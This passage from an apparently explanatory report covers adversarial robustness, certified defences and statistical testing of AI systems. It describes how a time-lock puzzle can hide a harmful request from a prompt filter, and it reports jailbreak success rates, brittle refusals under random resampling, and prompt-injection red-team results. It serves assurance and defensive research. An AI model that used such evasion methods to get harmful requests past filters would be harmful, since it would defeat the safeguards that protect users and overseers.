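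The war games are therefore weak evidence about what human commanders would do, with or without AI. They are somewhat better evidence about the advice a commander might get from a language model. The effect of that advice would depend on how often the commander followed it. The aircraft experiments don't show how often that would happen in a crisis, where there is no correct answer on a chart. Researchers could test this more directly by giving experienced officers the same crisis, varying only how aggressive the AI's advice was, and measuring how much their decisions changed.

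## Proofs about what robustness can and cannot guarantee

When an attack fails in an experiment, a better one might still succeed. A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has invented, but only under assumptions that may not hold in practice. Some proofs establish limits on how robust a model can be, and others guarantee that a particular output will not change.

### Why tiny changes add up

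The simplest proof concerns a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means that an image contains a gun. An attacker who wants to hide the gun, and can change each of the *n* values by at most ε, should lower every value with a positive weight and raise every value with a negative one. All the changes then push the score in the same direction:

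> largest change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A color image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255. If the weights average 0.01 in absolute size, changing every value by one step can shift the score by 5.9, though nobody looking at the image would see the difference. Under the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, that shift is enough to turn 95% confidence that there is a gun into 95% confidence that there isn't.

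Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every value goes up or down by one level at random, and all the weights are equally large, the score typically moves by only about 0.015. The attacker moves it 388 times as far, and 388 is the square root of the number of values. So the more values an image has, the less we can infer about a model's tolerance of attacks from its tolerance of random noise.

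This is the arithmetic behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. It is exact for linear models but only suggestive for neural networks.

### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a link between brittleness and adversarial vulnerability that does not require a linear model. They measured the size of a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. They used Gaussian noise, which adds to each value a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

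Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ convert a share back into z. Suppose a model gets noisy versions of an image wrong with probability μ, and μ is below one half. Then at least half of the noisy versions lie no further from an input that the model gets wrong than

> −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. The noise has a length of about 39 on a 224 × 224 color image. A typical noisy image is therefore more than 160 times closer to an error than to the original photograph.

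The reason is that nearly all the noisy versions lie at about the same distance from the original, as if on the surface of a sphere. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of a sphere's surface is very close to its equator, so a flat cut that removes only 1% of the surface must pass near the center. A flat boundary is the best case for the model, because typical noisy images are at least as close to an error region of any other shape with the same probability.

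The theorem applies to noisy images and does not establish how close the clean original is to an error. Ford and colleagues measured that distance separately on several networks and mostly found errors about as far away as a flat boundary would predict. One exception was a photograph of a panda. The predicted distance to an error with a particular wrong label was 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

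As a model's error rate in noise falls, the distance to its errors grows only slowly. If the model in the example were wrong once in ten million noisy images instead of once in a hundred, the distance would rise from 0.23 to 0.52. Raising the distance to 1 would require an error rate below one in 10²³. A model can therefore be extremely reliable in noise and still have errors close enough for an attacker to exploit.

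The link also provides a way to test a defense without designing an attack. Ford and colleagues tested several of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues had broken and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A buyer could run the same check in an afternoon and would have reason to be suspicious of a product that fails it.

However, adversarial training and training on noisy images both made networks worse at handling two other kinds of image corruption, fog and low contrast. An adversarially trained network was 55% accurate on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. If an army trained its drones this way to resist attacks, they might recognize objects less accurately in mist.

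### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

The limit that Ford and colleagues described follows from a model's own errors, so it would not apply to a model that made no errors in noise. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes limits of this kind from those that hold for every possible classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved several of the second kind in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018).

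One of their theorems treats an image with *n* values between 0 and 1 as a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. It rests on three assumptions:

- The classifier gives every point in the cube a label.
- It gives the class in question at most half of the cube.
- The images of that class are spread out enough that their probability density is nowhere more than *U* times that of an even spread over the cube.

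If these hold, the classifier either gets a random image from the class wrong or gives a different label to some image within Euclidean distance ε of it, with probability at least

> 1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If the images were spread evenly, *U* would be 1, and the probability at a distance of 1 would be at least 99.97% for any classifier. For comparison, opposite corners of the cube for a 224 × 224 color image are 388 apart.

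Real images are far from evenly spread through the cube. A random point in it looks like static on an old television, while neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colors. Suppose the images of a class evenly filled a smaller cube with sides half as long. *U* would then be 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129, which is equivalent to changing every value by about 85 gray levels. Anyone would notice that change. Photographs are probably much more concentrated than this, so the theorem has little bearing on small changes to them.

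Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, and they call the question in their title "ill-posed". Their experiments still suggest that the variety of images affects vulnerability to attack more than resolution does. Enlarged handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs have nearly the same number of values per image, but the much more varied photographs were far easier to attack. If that pattern holds generally, a detector that must recognize any vehicle in any landscape will be harder to protect than one that reads license plates.

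Human vision looks like a counterexample to the idea that adversarial examples are inevitable. A theorem about every classifier should also apply to people, which is why *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) applies such limits to human eyesight. Yet people easily recognize most of the altered photographs that fool networks. This is good evidence that small changes need not defeat every classifier, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody can compute a gradient for a brain, so attackers have never been able to search human vision for weak spots as thoroughly as they search a network.

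A classifier can also avoid the theorem by answering "don't know" for most of the cube. An attacker could still push an image into that region. For a gun detector with human reviewers, this takes up the reviewers' time, but that is much better than missing a gun.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and many features. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. The others are weak clues, each a random number whose average is shifted slightly toward the correct label.

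If each of 10,000 faint clues leans toward the correct label by 0.03, with a standard deviation of 1, a single faint clue is right only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right more than 99% of the time. So a classifier that uses the average beats one that relies on the strong clue. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make all the faint clues lean the other way, and the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong clue, which is always +1 or −1.

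Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an error rate of at most δ on ordinary examples is at most 19δ accurate under this attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76%. Using the strong clue alone gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More training data would not remove this tradeoff, because it comes from the task itself.

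The theorem shows that such a conflict can exist, but the task is artificial. Only experiments can show whether the conflict also arises with photographs. Bunzel's comparison showed that defended ImageNet models are less accurate on ordinary images. This fits the theory, but it could also mean that the training methods are still poor.

Human vision is a weaker counterexample here, because it may show that a robust classifier is possible without showing that one can match the best models' accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below those models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models exploit faint clues that people ignore. Military and police buyers therefore have reason to be careful about choosing the product with the highest score on ordinary images, since the last few points may come from clues that an enemy can reverse.

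### A limit on filtering prompts

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit on filters that screen prompts before a language model reads them. The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, a cryptographic tool that hides a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a set amount of computation. A puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes many steps that must be done in sequence, so extra computers don't speed it up.

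An attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle, then encodes the puzzle in the many small choices of wording in an innocent-looking prompt. A powerful model can decode the prompt, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time and has no other way to tell the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers think, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals when in use. Most importantly, it proves only that some model exists for which filtering fails, and Ball and colleagues built one for the purpose. They admit that its behavior may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a 2016 attack that exploited a supposedly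 theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal more than $60 million.

That is a fair warning, but the theorem rules out only a fast filter that is guaranteed to work on any model, however the model behaves inside. It does not show that filters for today's chatbots must fail, since no developer deliberately trains a chatbot to solve hidden puzzles. The proof might not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter would be expensive, and somebody would have to make sure it was trustworthy.

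Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, including filters that run longer than the model. Their proof depends on a definition of harm that they constructed so that harmful answers look exactly like safe ones. The result therefore matters most for outputs whose harm is hard to judge, such as a long business plan, and much less for a command to delete a database.

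### How randomized smoothing gives a guarantee

A certificate avoids these general limits by making a narrower promise about one input at a time. One of the most widely used methods is *randomized smoothing*, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee. It works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
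2. Run the classifier on every copy and return the most common answer, A. Let *p* be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the answer A.
3. Suppose an attacker changes the image by a Euclidean length *d*. The cloud of noisy copies moves by *d* but keeps its shape, so it still overlaps with the old cloud.
4. The attack takes away the most votes if all the copies with other answers lie on the side toward which the attacker moves the image, beyond a flat boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original.
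5. In that worst case, the probability of answer A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ).
6. This stays above one half, and A still wins, as long as *d* is smaller than

> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the noise formula from Ford and colleagues, with *p* in place of 1 − μ. The geometry that puts errors close to noisy images also prevents a small change from overturning a large majority.

For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the certified radius *R* is 1.16. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 color image, shifts each value by 0.76 gray levels, which is too little to see. Turning a 50 × 50 pixel patch from black to white is a change of length 87, about 75 times the radius. Certifying against that change with the same *p* would require a σ of about 37, or 37 times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognize anything through that much noise.

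Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if the network gives the same answer for every copy, a sample of this size can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 images. A school district that checks 36 million images a day would need about 46,000 cards running around the clock to certify them with the 2019 method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a variant that is nearly ten times faster, but the district would still need thousands of cards.

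The district could save most of this by skipping the radius calculation and only taking a vote among 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds per image. But the vote must abstain when the result is close, and an attacker can make it close. Cohen and colleagues warn that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can force frequent abstentions. The attacker could then overwhelm the reviewers with undecided cases, but would not get a wrong answer.

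### Networks with limits built in

Another method builds the guarantee into the network. A network's *Lipschitz constant* is the most its scores can change for each unit of change in the input. If designers know this constant, *L*, they can calculate a certificate from the gap between the two highest scores:

> certified radius = gap between the top two scores / (L × √2)

The method needs only one run of the network, and the result is certain instead of very likely. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains why an ordinary network can't simply use the same formula. The network's constant is usually unknown, and estimates that are quick to compute are so high that the certified radius is close to zero. In one example, an ordinary network had a large gap of 10.2 between its top two scores for a photograph, but an attack closed that gap within a distance of about 0.07.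 A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same photograph.

The best certificates for Euclidean distance currently come from smoothing and Lipschitz networks, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The best Lipschitz results on ImageNet are from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled such a network to two billion parameters. *Certified accuracy* in the table is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

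| Method | Images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
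| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The 2019 version of smoothing thus still beats the newest Lipschitz network at a radius of 1 on ImageNet, and later versions do better. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy of an image before classifying it.

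Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security. This objection seems weaker than the one about computation. With the same 100,000 copies, lowering the chance to one in a billion would reduce the largest possible radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

All these radii are small even by laboratory standards. Under the usual CIFAR-10 rules, an attacker can change every value by 8/255. That change has a length of 1.74, about four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table.

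Brau and colleagues emphasize that a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently mistakes a rake for a rifle, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearly identical image. Certified accuracy accounts for this by requiring the correct label, but someone using the system on a new image doesn't know the correct label and sees only the radius.

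Faulty software can also invalidate a certificate. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe how a check of one published certification program found exploitable flaws. In a demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits against changes of up to 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. A buyer therefore needs evidence that both the theorem and the program are correct.

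### Certificates against patches

Patch certificates come closer to what an attacker can do in front of a camera. They assume that the attacker can change the pixels in any way inside a small area, up to a stated size, but cannot change the rest of the image. The best-known method, PatchCleanser, covers part of the image with a mask, classifies what is left, and repeats this with masks in other places. At least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the answers disagree, a second round of masks helps decide which to trust. When the model labels an image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch up to the stated size can change the final answer.

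*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image, with 83.9% accuracy on clean images. Such a patch is about 32 × 32 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and changing it from black to pure white would be a change with a Euclidean length of about 55. Smoothing could not guarantee robustness to changes anywhere near that large. PatchCleanser's masks succeed because they limit where the attacker can make changes, regardless of how large those changes are.

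PatchCleanser depends heavily on how well the model classifies partly covered images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested it on German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the images for one network and 4.8% for another. Training the networks on masked signs, a simple change, raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points. However, each network was trained only once.

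The traffic-sign test used only digital patches. The guarantee should also cover a printed sticker of the same size, since the proof allows any content inside the patch. It would not cover a sticker that casts a shadow or reflects light onto the rest of the sign, because the proof assumes that the attack changes nothing outside the patch. Certification also took 666 runs of the model per image.

The main restriction is patch size. *CertMask* (2025), a later defense, considers patches covering up to 3% of an ImageNet image, or about 39 × 39 pixels. The 50 × 50 patch in the earlier example covers 5%. A printed shirt can cover far more of a picture of its wearer, and an attacker can make any pattern appear larger by walking toward the camera. Masks big enough to hide the shirt would also hide much of the person.

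Camera images usually contain several objects, but PatchCleanser handles only one label per image. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends it to images with several labels by treating each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question. This brings the guarantees closer to what surveillance requires, but the labels still don't give each object's location.

### Certificates for language models

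Text has no gray levels, so researchers measure changes to it by counting the words or characters altered. Brau and colleagues describe a method that certifies a text classifier against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. They know of no *transformer*, the kind of network behind modern language models, with certified radii comparable to those of older image networks. A transformer's attention mechanism, which lets each word affect how the model processes the others, has no fixed Lipschitz constant.

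*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts smoothing. The method keeps the fixed parts of a prompt, randomly removes parts of the rest many times, and combines the model's answers to the shortened copies. If an attacker has changed only a few words, many of these copies contain none of the changed words.

A simplified example shows how quickly this protection fails. Suppose a message has 200 words and each copy keeps 20 of them at random. If the attacker has replaced five words, about 59% of the copies contain none of the replacements, so a majority vote is safe as long as the model answers all of those copies correctly. With seven replaced words, the share falls to 47%, which is too small to guarantee a majority. With fifty, it is about 0.2%. Keeping fewer words per copy would allow more replacements but give the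 model less text to work with.

Cheng and colleagues report that their defense reduced the success rate of one type of automated jailbreak against Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model remained useful on 94.1% of harmless requests. They measured this drop with particular attacks and did not prove it. As with the prompt-injection defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, an attacker who adapted to the method might do much better. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to extend certificates to whole conversations, where an attacker has many more chances to add text.

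*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a system that looks for attacks in network traffic. The certificates cover changes up to a certain Euclidean length, but the test attacks were limited by the change to each feature separately, so many small changes could add up to a much greater length. The paper acknowledges that its certificates therefore don't cover all the test attacks, even though accuracy under attack stayed above the certified level. A buyer who compared only the two numerical limits could easily miss this mismatch.

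### The changes that attackers make

The table compares the certified radius in the smoothing example with the Euclidean length of some other changes to a 224 × 224 color image.

| Change | Length |
|---|---|
| Certified radius for σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Every value changed by one gray level | 1.52 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1.73 |
| Every value changed by 8/255 | 12.2 |
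| Whole image brightened by a tenth of the full range | 39 |
| Patch of 50 × 50 pixels turned from black to white | 87 |

The certificate doesn't cover even a single white pixel or a cloud moving away from the sun, so smoothing is almost useless as a guarantee against everyday brittleness. The model may well handle both changes correctly, since failing to certify an image doesn't prove that an attack exists.

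Certificates that cover only small changes to an input are most useful when an attacker has to stay close to the original. For example, someone who tampers with a satellite image before an analyst sees it may want to avoid visible traces. A burglar wearing a conspicuous pattern, or a soldier who covers a whole vehicle with netting, doesn't have to keep the change small.

Some attackers don't start by modifying an existing input. The program that beat KataGo played whole games of its own, and the EchoLeak attack used a newly written email. Certificates based on distance don't naturally apply to such cases, because there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to. A guarantee would instead have to show, for example, that no email can make the assistant send a file to a stranger. Current methods are far from being able to prove that about a language model, though ordinary software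 around the model can sometimes enforce it.

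## Statistical testing and how low a failure rate it can show

Certificates cover small changes to individual inputs, but a buyer also needs to know how often a system will fail in ordinary use. The usual way to estimate this is to run the system on many realistic cases and count the failures. Even if it fails on none of them, the number of cases limits how low a failure rate the test can show.

### The rule of three

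Suppose a system fails on each use with probability *p*, and the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is

> (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

This drops to 5% when *n* times *p* is about 3, because e⁻³ is just under 0.05. After *n* clean trials, a tester can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above

> 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

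Thirty thousand trials without a failure still leave a failure rate of one in 10,000 possible. At 100,000 uses a day, a system with that rate would fail about ten times a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show it. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and a system with that rate would still fail about once every ten days at the same usage. If the system fails once during a test of *n* trials, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and a second failure raises it to about 6.3/*n*.

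Showing that a gun detector's false-alarm rate is no higher than one in ten million takes 30 million images without a false alarm. A district with a thousand cameras might collect 36 million images a day, but images taken a second apart by the same camera are nearly identical, so a day's footage contains far fewer independent trials. Footage from one day in June also includes no low winter sun. The miss rate is harder to test because somebody has to stage or find every scene with a gun. Showing that the detector misses fewer than one gun in a thousand would take 3,000 independent scenes without a miss.

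Testers also need to record whether each error was a false alarm or a miss. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that counting a classifier's errors without separating the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be conservative. Sometimes it is hard to tell whether an error occurred at all. If a car's safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to decide whether the braking was necessary.

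### Why testing can't show extremely low rates

Civil aviation has long required some systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test software with an assumed one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at the same time until one failed would take 114 years on average.

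Developers are unlikely to save enough testing time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. The worst bugs tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and matters less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

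They also calculated how much confidence a failure-free run should give somebody who starts with no opinion about a program. If the program has run for *t* hours without failing, that person should give it a 50% chance of running another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of 9,000 more is only 10%.

Using two systems doesn't remove the need for extensive testing to show a very low failure rate. If two detectors each miss one case in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same case only once in 100 million. Testing each separately would take just 30,000 trials without a miss. But Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams fail together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. To show the joint failure rate directly, the tester would need about 300 million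 trials.

Testing is much more practical for systems that make few decisions and that testers can run quickly. Flight-control software processes ten or more inputs a second, so even a tiny error rate per input adds up. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take 1.3 years. A model that classifies ten buildings a day and is allowed one mistake in ten years would be even easier to test. That is one mistake in 36,500 decisions, which takes about 110,000 trials without an error to show. A computer could run these in an afternoon, but somebody would have to collect 110,000 realistic images and label them correctly.

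Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), after two decades of falling computing costs had made enormous simulated tests practical. But there was now more doubt about whether the simulator and the software grading the answers were right. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for.

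### Driverless cars and the value of earlier evidence

Driverless cars have the same problem on public roads. In 2013 human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as fatalities, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

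This calculation ignores everything engineers know about the car before it reaches the road. Bayesian methods can include such knowledge, but they normally require a *prior*, a complete description of how likely each failure rate was before the test. An assessor who picks a prior for convenience may add assumptions that nobody can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only a target failure rate ε, a confidence θ that the car already meets it, and a limit on how good any car could be. The method then uses the prior that fits these beliefs and gives the least favorable result.

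If there are no failures, the least favorable prior puts the safe cars exactly at the target and all the others just above the claimed rate *p*. The number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is then

> n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the target at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this target needs 69 million miles without a fatality to show that the car is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure. Neither can ever justify claiming a fatality rate below the target, because their stated beliefs give no reason to expect one.

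A single death greatly increases the number of miles needed to support a claim about a car's fatality rate. For a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula gives about 190 million miles without a death at 90% prior confidence. With one death, Zhao and colleagues' figure rises to 3.9 billion. This is because the cars that meet the target might be almost perfect, in which case a death is strong evidence that this car isn't one of them.

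The savings therefore depend on whether 90% is a reasonable starting point. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying partly on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop without machine learning, because engineers can verify these by established methods. A developer's record is weaker support for that figure. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the chance that a development method will succeed again as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if it has succeeded in all of *n* projects and nothing else is known. Eight successes would give 90%. But the new product would have to be similar to the old ones, and showing that eight earlier cars each met such a strict target would itself take billions of miles of driving.

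### Where fragile systems break the assumptions

The rule of three applies only if the system faces the same mix of cases in use as in the test. Suppose a drone's vision model passes 30,000 trials in clear weather, which gives a limit of one failure in 10,000 uses. If 1% of its real missions are in fog, where it fails 5% of the time, fog alone causes one failure in 2,000 uses, five times that limit. A test with the right share of fog would have included about 300 foggy trials and almost certainly exposed the problem. Passing another 30,000 clear-weather trials would have made the result more misleading, because the calculated limit would have halved while the real failure rate stayed the same.

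Browne and Bailey suggest that a military AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties where a physical system needs only a few test conditions. Three thousand sorties without a failure would put an upper limit of one in a thousand on the failure rate for the simulated mix of conditions. If commanders want the same assurance for fog, snow and dusk separately, they need 3,000 failure-free trials in each. Adding more trials does not cover conditions that the testers didn't think of.

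Updates cause a different problem, because the clean trials were run on the old version. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence an assessor can keep. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the required 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, it needs no more testing. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. That is more than the 69 million needed for a new car that the assessor already has 90% confidence in, because believing that a car is no worse than the old version is a weaker starting point than believing that it meets the target. Retraining a neural network can change its behavior on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update, so even 99% certainty may be hard to defend. Language-model developers replace their models every few months, and each time an assessor must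 decide again how much of the old evidence to keep.

Attackers violate the assumption most completely because they choose inputs that are likely to cause failures. A low average error rate in ordinary use therefore doesn't limit how often attacks succeed.

### Lower and upper limits on the worst case

For a given threat model, the relevant number is the share of cases in which at least one permitted attack would work. Red-teaming can only give a lower bound on this share, because it proves that some cases are vulnerable but may miss attacks that would work on others. Certificates give an upper bound, because no attack within the stated limit can work on a certified case.

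Suppose a red team takes 1,000 images and makes a model misclassify 260 of them, while certificates prove that the model will label 600 others correctly under any permitted change. The status of the remaining 140 is unknown, so between 26% and 40% of these images are vulnerable. A better attack could raise the lower figure, and a better proof could reduce the upper one. For images in general, sampling error widens the range by about three percentage points at each end.

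The rule of three can give too low a limit on an attack's success rate when red-team attempts are not independent. With all safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts in Anthropic's browser test of Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this would limit the success rate to about 0.3%. But there were only 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If the ten attempts tend to succeed or fail together, the test shows only that no more than about 2.7% of scenarios are vulnerable. Even this figure applies only to similar scenarios and to attacks no stronger than those in the test. There is no practical way to certify that an agent reading web pages will resist prompt injection, so tests usually give a lower limit on the worst-case success rate but no upper limit.

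### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so a request it refuses once may get a harmful answer on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. After 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% had produced something harmful at least once. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

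Generating 10,000 answers per request is expensive, and it still can't measure a rate of one in a million. *Importance sampling* makes the failures common on purpose and then corrects for this. Angell and colleagues did it in four steps:

1. Compare the model's internal activity on safe and harmful examples, and add the average difference while it writes. This produces an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often.
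2. Bring the unsafe version closer to the original, for example by letting the original take over after the first few words.
3. Sample answers from the unsafe version and have another model judge which are harmful.
4. Multiply each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original to its probability under the unsafe version, then average over all the answers.

For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to write each of them. The 50 answers then count as 0.005 failures, so the original's estimated failure rate is 0.005 in 500, or one in 100,000.

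On the team's benchmarks, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. With 500 samples, it could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers of commercial models don't have. It also requires an accurate judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, its errors would hide a true failure rate of one in a million. The unsafe version may also fail in different ways from the original, in which case a small sample could miss the original's failures.

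Some of the team's estimates are far lower, down to a few in a trillion. The team compared its results with at most 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to check such low estimates directly.

The estimates also show that the models' refusals were brittle. The team had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. One request to Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, but its worst rewording had a 19% chance. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore reveal little about the risk when thousands of users ask the same thing in their own words.

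### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues sent language models many randomly altered versions of the same harmful requests, with changes such as odd capital letters. The share of requests that had succeeded at least once rose predictably with the number of attempts, and the negative logarithm of that share followed a power law. On GPT-4o the share reached 89% after 10,000 attempts. The slow rise suggests that the chance of success differs enormously from case to case, as it did in the tests of agents.

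Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a similar regularity to predict how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be from a small test. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate, for each test query, the probability *p* that the model produces the unwanted behavior.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
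3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in *n*, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

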